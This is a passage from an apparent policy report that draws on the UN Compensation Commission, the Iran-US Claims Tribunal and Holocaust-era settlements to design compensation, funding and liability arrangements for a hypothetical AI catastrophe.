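The commission awarded $41.6 million for the losses themselves and $45 million in interest, most of which had built up while the claims waited. The average loss was about $39,000, far too little to justify a full arbitration. The Treasury first paid each successful claimant up to $10,000 and paid the rest of the losses later. The fund had grown to $57.8 million through investment, enough to cover the losses in full and 35 percent of the interest. Claimants received about two-thirds of what the commission had awarded them.

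The Justice Department thought the result compared well with other programmes. About twenty claimants sued the United States unsuccessfully for the unpaid interest, arguing that its settlement took their property without fair compensation.

### The Tribunal and the UNCC compared

The United Nations Compensation Commission (UNCC) resolved its roughly 7,000 claims from companies and governments at about 500 a year, ten times the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's rate for large claims. This comparison is fairer than one using the UNCC's overall speed, because the UNCC did not review its smallest claims individually. The UNCC was probably faster mainly because its panels worked largely from documents and never had to decide whether the respondent was liable.

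The same difference makes the Tribunal more expensive per claim. The UNCC spent $159 per claim and could not have afforded the Tribunal's procedure, in which three arbitrators consider opposing arguments in English and Farsi and both sides need lawyers. The two governments split the Tribunal's running costs equally, while Iraq's oil revenue paid for the UNCC's.

The parties get a reasoned decision on their own dispute in return for the extra expense. At least six of the nine members wrote separate opinions in the 2000 case about the security account, so either government could see where it had won or lost. The Tribunal's decisions have also helped later arbitrators apply the UN's arbitration rules. The UNCC's panels gave reasons too, but mostly for groups of claims, so a family with a small claim learned how much it would get but little about why.

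Unlike Iraq at the UNCC, Iran also had a share in running the Tribunal. It appointed three members, could defend itself in every case and could bring its own claims, which may explain why it still files claims there. Iran did not consent entirely freely, since the United States had frozen its assets, but it had leverage too because it was holding American hostages. A developer is a private company and would not be a party to any treaty, but it might agree to arbitration on similar terms if governments had frozen its bank accounts and offered to release part of the money.

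The developer's agreement would make awards easier to enforce. More than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention of 1958, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitral awards, so a claimant who won could pursue the developer's assets almost anywhere. Holders of UNCC awards could not do this and had to wait for payment from the fund. A tribunal for AI claims would still have to pay from a common fund and limit separate enforcement, at least while the developer kept up its payments, to prevent claimants from racing to seize its assets.

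### Two tracks for the invented case

One compromise is to have a tribunal decide claims from companies and governments, and an administrative body decide claims from individuals. In the hypothetical case, the tribunal would award $144 billion and the administrative body would pay $16 billion to 3.12 million people.

The administrative track looks affordable. If claims succeeded at the UNCC's overall rate, about 5.6 million people would file. At the UNCC's average of $159 per claim, deciding their claims would cost about $900 million, or 6 percent of what the commission would pay out. That average makes the estimate too high because it includes expensive company claims, but it also reflects older, lower prices.

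The tribunal track would not work as described. If companies and governments filed 7,000 claims, as they did at the UNCC, three chambers working at the Iran-US Claims Tribunal's pace would need 140 years. Thirty chambers could finish in 14 years, but they would need 90 arbitrators and would often decide the same question differently. There would probably be more than 7,000 claims, because a payment failure in 40 countries would hit hundreds of thousands of shops and cafés. Any that traded as companies would have to go before three arbitrators, even for a claim as small as a weekend's lost sales.

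Dividing claims by size, as the Algiers Declarations did, would work better. The administrative body would take every claim below a high threshold, whoever brought it, and the tribunal would hear only the largest 500 or so, which would take ten years at fifty a year. These cases justify full argument because a software company seeking $1 billion may have ignored warnings or connected the AI system to equipment that it was not fit to control. The developer could answer with a counterclaim, as Iran could. With any threshold, some claimants will be tempted to ask for less so that they are paid sooner, and others to inflate their claims to get a hearing.

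People on the administrative track would lose the chance to argue their own case. A surgeon whose injury ended a well-paid career would receive the same $50,000 as everyone else with a serious injury, with no explanation beyond the rule. The developer would lose most of its chance to contest her claim. This is a good trade for the three million people with small losses, since none of them could afford to arbitrate a $2,000 claim. The 120,000 people who were seriously injured or bereaved could reasonably object. There are too many of them for full hearings, but the body could let them ask a second official to review unusual cases.

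Claimants before the tribunal would wait far longer, and the two tracks might contradict each other. For example, the administrative body could pay 50,000 people for harm from a blackout in one country, and the tribunal could then find in its sixth year that the AI system had nothing to do with the blackout. The body could hardly ask for the money back, but if it didn't, the electricity company would get nothing for a blackout its customers had been compensated for. Making one technical inquiry's findings binding on both bodies would avoid most such conflicts, but the developer would then fight hardest at the inquiry, because all $160 billion would depend on it.

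Both tracks would also draw on the same $40 billion. The governments negotiating how to divide it would have $64 billion of claims themselves, the same conflict of interest that the State Department had in 1990. They could reserve $16 billion for individuals before either track opened, which would leave $24 billion for the other $144 billion of awards, or about 17 cents on the dollar. Governments are more likely to accept this in the first weeks after the disaster, before their finance ministries have added up their own losses.

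## Making private companies pay: the Holocaust-era and forced-labour programmes

Iraq and Iran paid as states, out of oil revenue. The closest precedents for private companies financing mass compensation, as an AI developer would have to, date from the late 1990s, when Swiss banks, German manufacturers and European insurers agreed to pay for wrongs more than fifty years old. No court had ordered them to pay. They agreed largely to end lawsuits in the United States and protect their business there.

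| | Swiss bank settlement | German foundation | Insurance commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid | UBS and Credit Suisse | The German state and about 6,500 companies | European insurers |
| Sum | $1.25 billion | 10.1 billion marks (€5.2 billion) | About $306 million |
| People paid | 458,400 | 1.66 million | About 48,000 |
| Evidence | Bank records, or a credible story if the records were gone | Documents, or other credible proof | Any plausible sign of a policy |
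| Agreed | 1998 | 1999–2000 | 1998 |
| Last payments | 2020 | 2007 | 2007 |

### How the Swiss banks came to settle

After 1945, relatives of people killed in the Holocaust asked Swiss banks for the money in the victims' accounts. The banks often denied that an account existed, or asked for a death certificate, which the Nazis rarely issued. As late as 1996 the banks reported only 775 dormant accounts, worth about $32 million. Gribetz and Reig (2019) tell this history in *Special Masters' Final Report on the Swiss Banks Holocaust Settlement Distribution Process*. They managed the distribution of the settlement for the court and criticise the banks severely, but many of their figures come from an audit that the banks paid for.

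In 1996 and 1997 lawyers for survivors and heirs filed class actions against Swiss banks in American courts, accusing them of keeping victims' deposits and laundering Nazi loot and the profits of slave labour. In 1966 an American court had dismissed a suit over slave labour for the chemical company IG Farben, partly because deciding some 200,000 claims would be too complicated and costly. Most of the Holocaust-era suits against other European companies in the 1990s also failed, either because they came too late or because judges thought the dispute unsuitable for a court, according to UC Law San Francisco's *Connecting Past and Present in Holocaust-Era Class Actions*. The Swiss ambassador asked Edward Korman, the federal judge in New York who had the Swiss cases, to dismiss them as a violation of Swiss sovereignty, but Korman pressed both sides to settle.

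The banks faced greater threats outside the courtroom than in it. In January 1997 a guard caught Union Bank of Switzerland shredding Holocaust-era documents, and newspapers around the world reported it. The finance officers of New York City and New York State, who helped decide which banks handled public money, later announced sanctions that would begin in September 1998. In August 1998 UBS and Credit Suisse agreed to pay $1.25 billion, with no contribution from the Swiss government. The Independent's *Holocaust campaigners secure $1.25bn Swiss bank settlement* reported that this was double what the banks had called their final offer.

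Swiss critics objected, correctly, that nobody had calculated this sum from what the banks owed. The audit, led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, did not report until sixteen months later. It found that Swiss banks had held about 6.9 million accounts between 1933 and 1945, and that no records survived for 40 percent of them. It identified 54,000 accounts that had probably or possibly belonged to victims, worth between $642 million and $1.36 billion. These accounts alone could have used up the fund, which also had to compensate slave labourers, refugees whom Switzerland had turned away or mistreated, and people whose looted property might have passed through the country.

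### The Claims Resolution Tribunal

A tribunal in Zurich decided who owned the accounts. It began in 1997, before the settlement, as a panel of arbitrators. In three and a half years it resolved 9,918 claims to 2,308 accounts, according to *Due Process in International Mass Claims*, by van Houtte, who was one of the arbitrators, and Yi. From 2001 the tribunal worked for Korman's court and operated more like an administrative office than a panel of judges.

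Families whose accounts appeared in the surviving records received more than $184,000 on average. Claimants with a credible story but no documents received $7,250, because the banks had destroyed many of the records that might have supported their claims.

The work was slow. Staff had to study more than 1.5 million possible matches between claimants' relatives and account holders, and by June 2007 they had made only 2,362 awards. Owners and heirs eventually got back almost $720 million.

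The court used simpler rules for everyone else. Nearly every major user of slave labour had banked in Switzerland, so the court presumed that the profits had passed through the country. It paid about 198,000 former slave labourers or their heirs $1,450 each. It also spent more than $256 million on food, medicine and care for survivors in need instead of trying to trace looted property, which would have been impossible for millions of people. The programme made its last payments in 2020, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of New York's *Chronology*. Interest and a tax exemption had helped raise the total to nearly $1.285 billion.

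The banks had promised the auditors their full support, but they gave the claims process less. Volcker wanted to open all 4.1 million accounts with surviving records to public scrutiny. With limited exceptions, the Swiss banking regulator gave access to only 36,000, and at first allowed the publication of just 21,000. Korman made cooperation a condition of approving the settlement, but Gribetz and Reig report that the tribunal still lacked the access that the audit had led people to expect. Governments that settle with an AI developer should therefore get its logs before they release it from lawsuits, since it will have much less reason to hand them over afterwards.

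### Germany's foundation for forced labourers

German companies faced similar suits from people they had forced to work during the war. In September 1999 two federal judges in New Jersey dismissed cases against Ford, Degussa and Siemens. Three months later German industry and the German government agreed to pay 10 billion marks anyway. The plaintiffs could still appeal, new suits were possible, and companies with large American sales did not want years of publicity about slave labour.

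The result was the foundation "Remembrance, Responsibility and Future", created by a law that took effect in August 2000. About 6,500 companies contributed 5.1 billion marks and the German state 5 billion, according to the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archives. Companies gave under 800,000 marks on average, although the largest gave far more. Many contributors had not existed during the war or had not used forced labour, but joined out of solidarity or to protect German exports.

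The law set the amounts by type of labour. People who had worked as prisoners in concentration camps or ghettos could receive up to 15,000 marks (about €7,700). People the Nazis had deported to work in industry under prison-like conditions could receive up to 5,000 marks (about €2,600). The foundation's partner organisations could pay smaller amounts to others, such as farm workers. Applicants had to submit documents if any existed. If none did, they could make their case credible by other means.

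Seven partner organisations processed the applications and paid €4.4 billion to 1.66 million people in 98 countries between June 2001 and 2007, according to the EVZ Foundation, as the foundation now calls itself. The average payment was about €2,650. The foundation paid more than three times as many people as the Swiss programme in about a third of the time, mainly because its staff only had to establish what kind of labour a person had done, not what the person had earned or lost.

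The foundation could have started paying sooner, but payments began only after German industry had obtained protection from further legal claims, as Reuters' *Germany ends war chapter with "slave fund" closure* (2007) recounts. The US government had promised to tell American judges that dismissing such suits would serve its foreign policy, but some judges took months to dismiss them. The German parliament declared the companies sufficiently protected from lawsuits at the end of May 2001, and the first payments followed two weeks later. By then, survivors in their eighties had waited ten months since the law creating the foundation took effect. Each recipient also had to give up any further claim for forced labour against German companies.

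By Reuters' count, ten million people had worked as forced labourers, so about one in six received anything, and some of the money went to heirs. Most of the others had died by 2000. Tens of thousands more lacked the necessary evidence, according to NS-Dokumentationszentrum München's *EVZ*. The foundation also excluded most prisoners of war, including Italian soldiers whom Germany had interned and put to work. Critics still argue that the payments were too small and came far too late, according to DW's *Germany* (2026).

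### Insurers that judged their own claims

Many Jewish families in Europe had bought life insurance before the war and never received the money. American states license insurers, so state regulators could threaten to shut European companies out of an important market. In August 1998 several insurers, the regulators and Jewish organisations set up the International Commission on Holocaust Era Insurance Claims, with former US secretary of state Lawrence Eagleburger as chairman.

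The commission wrote the rules and supervised the process, but the insurers decided the claims. Two-thirds of claimants could not name the company that had insured their relatives, so the commission searched for the insurer and published a list of about 500,000 policyholders. Claimants did not need to have the policy. If there was credible evidence that one had existed, the insurer had to show it had already paid. Van Houtte and Yi count 91,558 claims and more than 48,000 offers by June 2007, three months after the commission closed. Many offers were flat humanitarian payments of $1,000 for claims that company records did not support.

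Survivors' advocates complained throughout that insurers were rejecting good claims, and almost half of all claims ended without an offer. Some of those claims must have been mistaken, because the companies' records had gaps and many families were guessing. But nobody could be confident that the rejections were fair, because the companies that would have to pay had decided the claims. In 2002, a federal judge in New York considering one of the lawsuits compared the commission to a company store. An AI commission that let the developer assess claims would save money, but claimants would distrust it for the same reason.

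American courts nevertheless protected the insurers. California had ordered every insurer doing business in the state to disclose its Holocaust-era policies or lose its licence. In 2003 the US Supreme Court struck down the law by five votes to four because it interfered with the president's policy of encouraging claimants and insurers to use the commission. A federal appeals court later dismissed individual suits against the Italian insurer Generali on similar grounds.

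### What the companies bought

The Swiss banks paid in return for releases that covered the Swiss state and almost all Swiss companies, most of which contributed nothing. Seventeen Jewish organisations also promised not to sue over the same conduct, support anyone else's suit or call for sanctions. UBS, which took over Credit Suisse in 2023, says the settlement "covers facts known and unknown and later discovered" and has relied on it during a new review of Credit Suisse's wartime conduct.

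Korman accepted the amount reluctantly. He wrote that the victims should have received far more in a perfectly just world, but that their lawyers could not have done better. He was probably right, given how many similar suits failed. The settlement also encouraged the German and insurance negotiations.

None of the payers accepted legal liability. The German parliament acknowledged political and moral responsibility, while the companies called their contributions voluntary. Many survivors resented this as much as the low sums, because they wanted the companies to admit that they had owed the money. Companies facing other lawsuits will rarely agree to that, and insisting on it would have delayed payments while survivors were dying every month.

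### What would bring an AI developer to the table

In all three cases, American courts and officials put pressure on foreign companies. Most of the leading AI developers are American, so the US government would have a national industry to defend, as the Swiss government did in the 1990s, and other governments would have to apply the pressure.

American courts would at least have clear jurisdiction over an American developer, but they can still decline a case that another country's courts could hear. After gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, a New York judge sent the victims' suits to India, where the company settled for $470 million in 1989. American courts could likewise decline suits from victims of an AI failure in Kenya or Brazil.

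Even for victims inside the United States, the law is unsettled. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports few precedents on who pays for damage by rogue agents, or on how careful developers must be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks both want to hold developers financially responsible under existing law, which they consider more effective than new rules. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may not be strong enough. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan proposes that courts let a jury decide a negligence case whenever a model does something closely resembling a crime or an intentional wrong, even if the victim has no other evidence of carelessness. This would help victims greatly, because normally only the developer knows how it trained and tested the model.

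Several members of Congress want to go further by statute:

- On 1 October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed civil and criminal liability for developers and operators whose AI agents hack other systems, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports.
- A week later Representative Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.
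- The SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of the three main federal AI bills.

None of these bills had become law by early December. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Their prospects will improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but President Trump has so far rejected new AI safeguards and could veto such bills. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only within the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A new liability law might therefore do little for a family in Nairobi, even if it made an American developer much more eager to settle claims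 in the United States.

State law may matter sooner. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of AI, proposes a model bill for state legislatures that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or a lack of human control. The institute objects that developers use contracts to pass liability to business customers that can do little to test the models. In the invented case, such contracts could leave the companies that built the agent system into their products paying most of the compensation.

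Congress could still take this power away from the states. A Senate draft in September combined a duty of care for AI companies with a ban on state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Hashim and colleagues note that the three main bills under consideration in December would all leave stronger state laws in place. This matters because, in the insurance cases, state regulators helped get the companies to negotiate, and the federal government then limited what states could do to them.

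The Swiss and German suits suggest that a developer might pay before the law is settled. The German companies agreed to 10 billion marks just after winning in court, because they were worried about their American business as a whole. A developer would have similar worries if 40 governments threatened to stop buying its products or to suspend its licences. Its reputation would matter too, since hospitals and banks will not want to depend on a supplier that is fighting bereaved families. This pressure is strongest when a company needs something soon, such as approval for a merger or investors for a share sale.

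### Where the comparison breaks down

The companies that settled in the 1990s could easily afford to. The $1.25 billion Swiss settlement was well under a year's combined profit for the two banks that paid it, and the German state covered half the cost of the foundation. The hypothetical AI fund of $40 billion is 32 times the Swiss settlement, and valid awards total four times the fund. A developer that could go bankrupt might gain little from agreeing to pay more than it has for a release from further claims.

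The harm was also long over, so the number of Holocaust victims could not grow, and the companies' potential bill fell as survivors died. After an AI catastrophe, injured people may need treatment for decades, and new victims may appear if copies of the faulty system are still running. If a release like the one UBS describes were in force, and engineers discovered two years later that the same fault had corrupted medical records in another ten countries, patients there would have no claim left. Governments could limit the release to harm that the technical inquiry has already identified, but the developer would pay less for a narrower release.

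The bankers and industrialists who settled in the 1990s had mostly been children during the war, or not yet born, so they could express regret for what their predecessors had done. An AI developer's executives would be negotiating over their own decisions from the previous year, possibly under threat of prosecution, and would probably be more reluctant to disclose records or apologise.

It is also harder to see who could promise the developer an end to the lawsuits. Seventeen organisations could credibly endorse the Swiss settlement on behalf of Jewish survivors, but no existing group represents three million shopkeepers, patients and bank customers in 40 countries. The victims' governments could give up the claims for them, as the United States did with the small claims against Iran, but each government that refused would leave the developer exposed to another set of suits.

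A developer might still want to settle with individuals first, because their claims would attract the most public sympathy and make up a fraction of the total cost. The three programmes of the 1990s likewise directed most of their money to individuals and their heirs. Companies and governments would object that the developer was spending money that might otherwise go to them. If the developer later went bankrupt, a court could try to recover some of the payments.

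## Finding the money

A developer could be willing to pay every victim and still not have the money. Iraq was in that position in 1991, with $42 billion of foreign debt by its own count and no oil exports to repay it from. The Security Council took a percentage of Iraq's earnings from oil sales rather than asking for a lump sum, and continued, with one long break, until the UNCC had paid every award.

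### Collecting a share of the oil revenue

The Secretary-General had offered five ways to collect the money, as the United Nations plan of May 1991 explains. In the simplest, Iraq would pay the fund itself within 30 days of each shipment. In another, the fund would take part of the oil and sell it. The Governing Council chose a method in which buyers paid into a UN account before Iraq received anything. The United Nations Compensation Commission's *Arrangements for Ensuring Payments to the Compensation Fund* (1991) describes the steps:

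1. Iraq's state oil company agreed a sale with a buyer.
2. The buyer's bank guaranteed payment to the UN account.
3. UN agents at the loading terminal or pipeline checked the contract and compared the price with the market. They could stop the shipment.
4. An independent inspector certified the quantity and quality of the oil.
5. The buyer paid the UN account, which sent a fixed share to the compensation fund and the rest to Iraq.

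The Governing Council tried to close loopholes. If Iraq sold oil too cheaply, the fund would take the shortfall from other money in the account. If Iraq bartered oil for goods, it had to pay the fund's share in cash beforehand. Neighbouring countries would report oil that left by truck. The Council also wanted legal immunity for the oil in transit and for both accounts, so that Iraq's older creditors could not seize the money first.

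These arrangements were to start when the Security Council lifted its embargo on Iraq, which it did only in 2003. Until then, a stricter version operated under the oil-for-food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy humanitarian supplies. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* notes that Saddam Hussein's government could not access the account that held the programme's revenue. After 2003, buyers paid into an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the fund received its share from that account.

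The Security Council capped the share of Iraq's oil revenue that went to compensation at 30 percent. Secretary-General Pérez de Cuéllar had estimated in *Lettre datée du 30 mai 1991* (1991) that Iraq could export $21 billion of oil a year by 1993. Civilian imports would need about 48 percent of that and debt payments 22 percent, which left 30 percent for compensation and nothing for importing weapons. The United States wanted 50 percent, according to *De Cuellar Wants Iraq to Pay 30% of Oil Revenues for Compensation* (1991), in the oil newsletter MEES.

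### Awards without money

The estimate of $21 billion did not help claimants, because Iraq refused for more than five years to sell oil on the UN's terms. The rates below come from the United Nations Compensation Commission's *The Compensation Fund* and from the Commission's decisions.

| Period | Fund's share of oil revenue | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 to late 1996 | 30% | Almost no legal exports |
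| December 1996 to December 2000 | 30% | Oil-for-food programme |
| December 2000 to May 2003 | 25% | More money for humanitarian needs |
| May 2003 to September 2014 | 5% | New government, embargo lifted |
| October 2014 to December 2017 | None | War against Islamic State |
| 2018 | 0.5% | Deposits resume |
| 2019 | 1.5% | |
| 2020 to January 2022 | 3% | Kuwait's last award paid off |

In October 1992 the UN Security Council, in Resolution 778, told governments to hand over Iraqi oil money that they had frozen in 1990. No country had to transfer more than $200 million, and the UN would repay the transfers with interest once Iraq exported oil again. The compensation fund would receive 30 percent of the money. By November 1994 this had brought the fund almost $60 million, enough for its running costs and one small payment to claimants (Bettauer 1995, *The United Nations Compensation Commission*).

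*Between Iraq and a Hard Place* (Owen, 1998) explains that governments held billions of dollars of Iraqi money, but most preferred to save it for their own citizens' claims. The UNCC made its first payment in June 1994, when it sent $2.7 million to people who had been injured or had lost a relative. The next payment came sixteen months later. By the end of 1997 the UNCC had awarded more than $6 billion but, for lack of money, had paid only $726 million, or about 12 percent.

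Even the oil-for-food programme was unreliable at first. Iraq rejected it in April 1995, accepted it in May 1996 and began exporting that December. In the first six months Iraq sold $2.16 billion of oil, and the fund received $497 million. Iraq then stopped selling for two months, blaming late deliveries of humanitarian goods. Owen cites American reports that by December 1997 smugglers were moving 180,000 tonnes of Iraqi oil a month, from which the fund got nothing. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, later estimated that Iraq made between $7.4 billion and $12.8 billion in illicit revenue by exploiting weak controls on the programme.

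In 2003 the Security Council cut the fund's share of oil revenue from 25 to 5 percent. The UNCC limited payments to $200 million a quarter until September 2005, by which time income had exceeded expectations. It had decided every claim by then, but in 2006 GAO still counted almost $32.2 billion in unpaid awards. Gaffey reports that the UNCC never paid interest on its awards, largely because it lacked the money. Inflation therefore reduced the value of each award until it was paid.

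By 2014 only one award was outstanding, the $14.7 billion that the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation had won for oil wells that Iraqi troops set on fire (Aldroubi, *UN ends compensation mission after Iraq pays $52.4bn to Kuwait*). After Islamic State seized much of Iraq, the Iraqi government asked to postpone its contributions, and Kuwait agreed. Under the United Nations Compensation Commission's *Decision concerning the level of Iraq's oil proceeds* (2014), Iraq even got back the deposits it had made since October. After two more postponements, Iraq proposed increasing its contributions gradually. The Commission adopted the proposal in *Resumption of deposits to the Compensation Fund* (2017), and payments restarted in April 2018. An injured shopkeeper probably could not have waited as long as Kuwait did.

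### What made oil suitable

Iraq earned almost all its export revenue from oil, which is hard to hide in large quantities. Most of it left through a few terminals and pipelines, where inspectors could measure it, and oil had a known market price. There were also few buyers, and 51 contracts covered all legal exports in the first half-year of oil-for-food. The Security Council controlled whether Iraq could sell at all. The Governing Council could change the funding arrangements only by consensus, so Iraq could not pay less unless every member agreed.

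Little of this is true of AI. Developers may have millions of customers, and what they sell has no standard price or unit. Governments could still collect a levy on revenue by ordering app stores, cloud companies and banks to hold back a share of each payment, but it would be difficult to decide what counts as AI revenue. If a company builds a model into its office software and charges one price for everything, it can attribute most of that price to the rest of the software. A developer might also pay for computing with shares or access to its models, which would raise the same problem as Iraq's barter deals. A model that anyone can download for free earns no sales revenue.

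A levy on computing would be easier to check. A few manufacturers make most of the specialised chips that developers use, and those chips sit in large data centres with measurable electricity use. Developers that give their models away would pay too, at least while training them. But the levy would also fall on medical researchers and weather forecasters unless governments exempted them, and a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for the same number of chips. Governments might base the levy on revenue for most developers and on computing for those that give their models away.

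The main obstacle is that no authority controls the AI industry's revenue as the Security Council controlled Iraq's oil revenue. The United States and China could tax their own developers but might refuse to do so to compensate foreign victims. Other governments could tax AI sales in their own countries. If the 40 countries in the invented case accounted for half of the industry's sales, a levy there would raise half as much as a worldwide levy at the same rate.

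### A levy in the invented case

If the AI industry earned $200 billion a year, a worldwide levy of 5 percent, the rate Iraq paid from 2003, would raise $10 billion a year. It would take four years to collect $40 billion and sixteen to collect $160 billion.

These figures depend heavily on revenue. If it grew by 20 percent a year, the levy would raise $160 billion in 8 years instead of 16. If customers abandoned AI products after the disaster and revenue fell by half, it would take 32 years. The levy must also cover the whole industry to work at this rate. If only the responsible developer paid, and it earned a quarter of the industry's revenue, the levy would raise $2.5 billion a year. With $40 billion already in the fund, the other $120 billion would take 48 years, by which time many of the injured would be dead and the developer might have gone out of business.

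An industry-wide levy makes companies pay for a competitor's failure, which they will call unfair. The objection has some merit, although these companies also profit from public trust in AI and would benefit from an orderly settlement. The commission could partly address the objection by later recovering money from the responsible developer and reducing the other companies' contributions.

### Insurance

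Insurance could provide a large sum immediately after a disaster in return for much smaller yearly payments. But insurers are wary of AI. *When Algorithms Sail Without Owners* (Afroze, 2026) reports that W.R. Berkley has introduced an "absolute" exclusion for several types of business policy, which removes cover for claims over any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG and Great American have also moved to exclude AI risks. Munich Re, Beazley and Chubb do offer specialised AI cover, but Afroze finds this market expensive and fragmented.

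The cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff wrote in Tufts Now in 2026 that most of the new insurance policies cover a narrow range of risks, some of which older policies already covered. She cites a 2025 report that OpenAI could not buy as much insurance as it might need for lawsuits. Some developers have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That may be enough for a copyright settlement, but investors are unlikely to leave tens of billions of dollars idle in case of a catastrophe.

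Insurers have good reason to be cautious about AI, because they set prices from past losses and AI has a short history that goes out of date quickly. They also rely on most customers not claiming at once, whereas one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of companies on the same day. Wolff compares AI with cyber insurance, which became easier to buy as insurers collected data on attacks. Small AI failures may provide similar data, but insurers will learn little from them about the cost of a disaster in 40 countries.

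Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for nuclear operators. This would stop a developer from taking large risks knowing that bankruptcy limits what it can lose, and would give insurers a reason to inspect its work. But compulsion alone does not create more cover. If a law required each developer to hold $40 billion of insurance and no insurer would sell it, the government would have to lower the requirement, provide the cover itself or shut the developers down.

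### Industry pools

Afroze proposes that companies insure one another, as shipowners have done since 1855. Twelve mutual clubs cover more than 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage. They share claims above $10 million and buy insurance together for larger ones, up to $3.1 billion for a single claim. If that runs out, the members have promised to contribute more, which brings the total to about $9 billion.

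Her AI pools would cover finance, healthcare and employment. Developers and the organisations that use their systems would have to join if they were above a certain size, so that careful companies could not opt out and leave only reckless ones in the pool. Contributions would depend on how much AI a member used and how well it managed the risks. Victims could claim without proving fault, and the pool would then try to recover the money from any member that had broken the rules. Such a pool would resemble a small permanent claims commission and give staff experience before a catastrophe.

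These amounts are far too small for the invented disaster. Even the shipping clubs' $9 billion would cover less than 6 percent of the $160 billion in awards. Afroze mentions the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which did not involve AI but caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide, more than the clubs' whole arrangement could cover. Ships also rarely sink together, while every hospital in an AI pool might be using the same model, so after a serious failure the members that had to provide extra money would themselves be victims.

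American nuclear law offers a larger example. If a reactor accident costs more than the operator's insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors must also contribute, up to a limit per reactor. With more than ninety reactors, the insurance and contributions total about $16 billion, which happens to equal the total of the individual awards in the invented case. If ten AI developers shared that sum, each would owe $1.6 billion, but one of them might be the company that caused the disaster and went bankrupt.

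### Catastrophe bonds

Investors might accept risks that insurers refuse. Insurers already sell catastrophe bonds to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes that AI developers sell similar bonds to cover AI disasters. Investors would put money into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay them a high return. If a defined disaster occurred, some or all of the money would go towards compensation and the investors would lose it.

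Reti and Weil guess that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money in an average year and would demand an extra four to six times that amount for taking the risk, so the developer would pay 10 to 14 percent a year. If five developers each paid $10 million, they could support $350 million to $500 million of cover. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, especially if governments made the bonds compulsory. Reti has a commercial interest in the idea because he runs a company that measures AI risk, but the article presents these figures as rough estimates.

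At those prices, $40 billion of cover would cost $4 billion to $5.6 billion a year. Over four years without a disaster, developers would spend $16 billion to $22 billion and the fund would keep none of it, whereas a 5 percent levy would leave the fund with $40 billion. But the bonds would make the whole $40 billion available even if disaster struck in the first month. It is doubtful that anyone could sell so many bonds, because an AI disaster would probably also cause AI shares to crash, and investors would lose money on both. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares.

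The contract must also define what counts as a disaster. If investors pay only after a court has awarded damages, victims may wait for years. Tying payment to a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining control of more than a set amount of resources, would release the money sooner, but the disaster that actually happens might not fit the definition. Reti and Weil suggest moving the money into a protected account when such an event occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability. For a claims commission, the technical inquiry's findings would work better than a court ruling because they would come earlier. The contract would have to require payment to the commission, not to the developer or its other creditors.

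The yearly payments could also encourage safety, because Reti and Weil would charge developers more if independent assessors gave them a poor safety rating. This would be an advantage even if the bonds never cover more than a small part of a catastrophe. A levy could use the same ratings, which would address some of the careful companies' complaints.

### Before or after the disaster

None of the private sources comes close to $160 billion, which leaves a levy and taxpayers. Governments can borrow large sums within days, and they may have to, since hospitals cannot wait for the first year's levy. Tran's objection to leaving taxpayers with the losses is weaker if the government only lends the money. Resolution 778 is a modest precedent, because it provided for repaying governments from later oil sales. But most governments refused to hand over frozen money in the 1990s, so governments should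 commit to such loans in advance.

If governments start a levy after the disaster, they know who caused it and roughly how much they need. But by then the industry's income may be falling, and its lawyers will be occupied with litigation. Iraq's oil exports brought the fund no money until more than five years after the ceasefire, even though the Security Council had settled liability at once.

If governments start the levy early, they can collect while the industry is growing, including from companies that later fail. They can also settle the definition of revenue before $160 billion depends on it. But finance ministries may spend the money on something else, and developers may treat their payments as permission to be careless. Nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is, so there is no good way to decide how large the fund should be. A reasonable first target would be enough to pay individuals.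 In the invented case that is $16 billion, which the levy would raise in about nineteen months.

Governments could agree at the same time on a larger levy that would begin only after a disaster, and on loans to cover the delay. In the invented case, they would lend the fund $120 billion, which the industry would repay through the levy. At 4 percent interest, a levy of $10 billion a year would pay off the loan in about seventeen years. If the disaster halved the industry's revenue, the levy would bring in $5 billion a year, barely more than the first year's interest of $4.8 billion, and repayment would take about eighty years. The governments would then have to raise the rate on a shrinking industry or leave taxpayers to bear much of the cost.

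## How much the responsible party can bear

When a state would need eighty years to repay a debt, there are two arguments for demanding only part of it. First, the people who pay are mostly taxpayers and patients who did not cause the harm. Second, a government that must hand over whatever it earns has little reason to earn more, so a smaller demand may bring in more money. The argument against a limit is that victims must bear each dollar of loss that the state is excused from paying.

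### Germany after 1919

In the Treaty of Versailles, the Allies held Germany responsible for their losses in the First World War but acknowledged that it could not cover all of them. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who had resigned from the British delegation, warned that the demands would impoverish Germany and destabilise Europe. In 1921 the Allies set the bill at 132 billion gold marks, then about $33 billion. About 82 billion marks of this was in bonds that Germany would have to service only if its economy recovered, and few negotiators expected it ever would.

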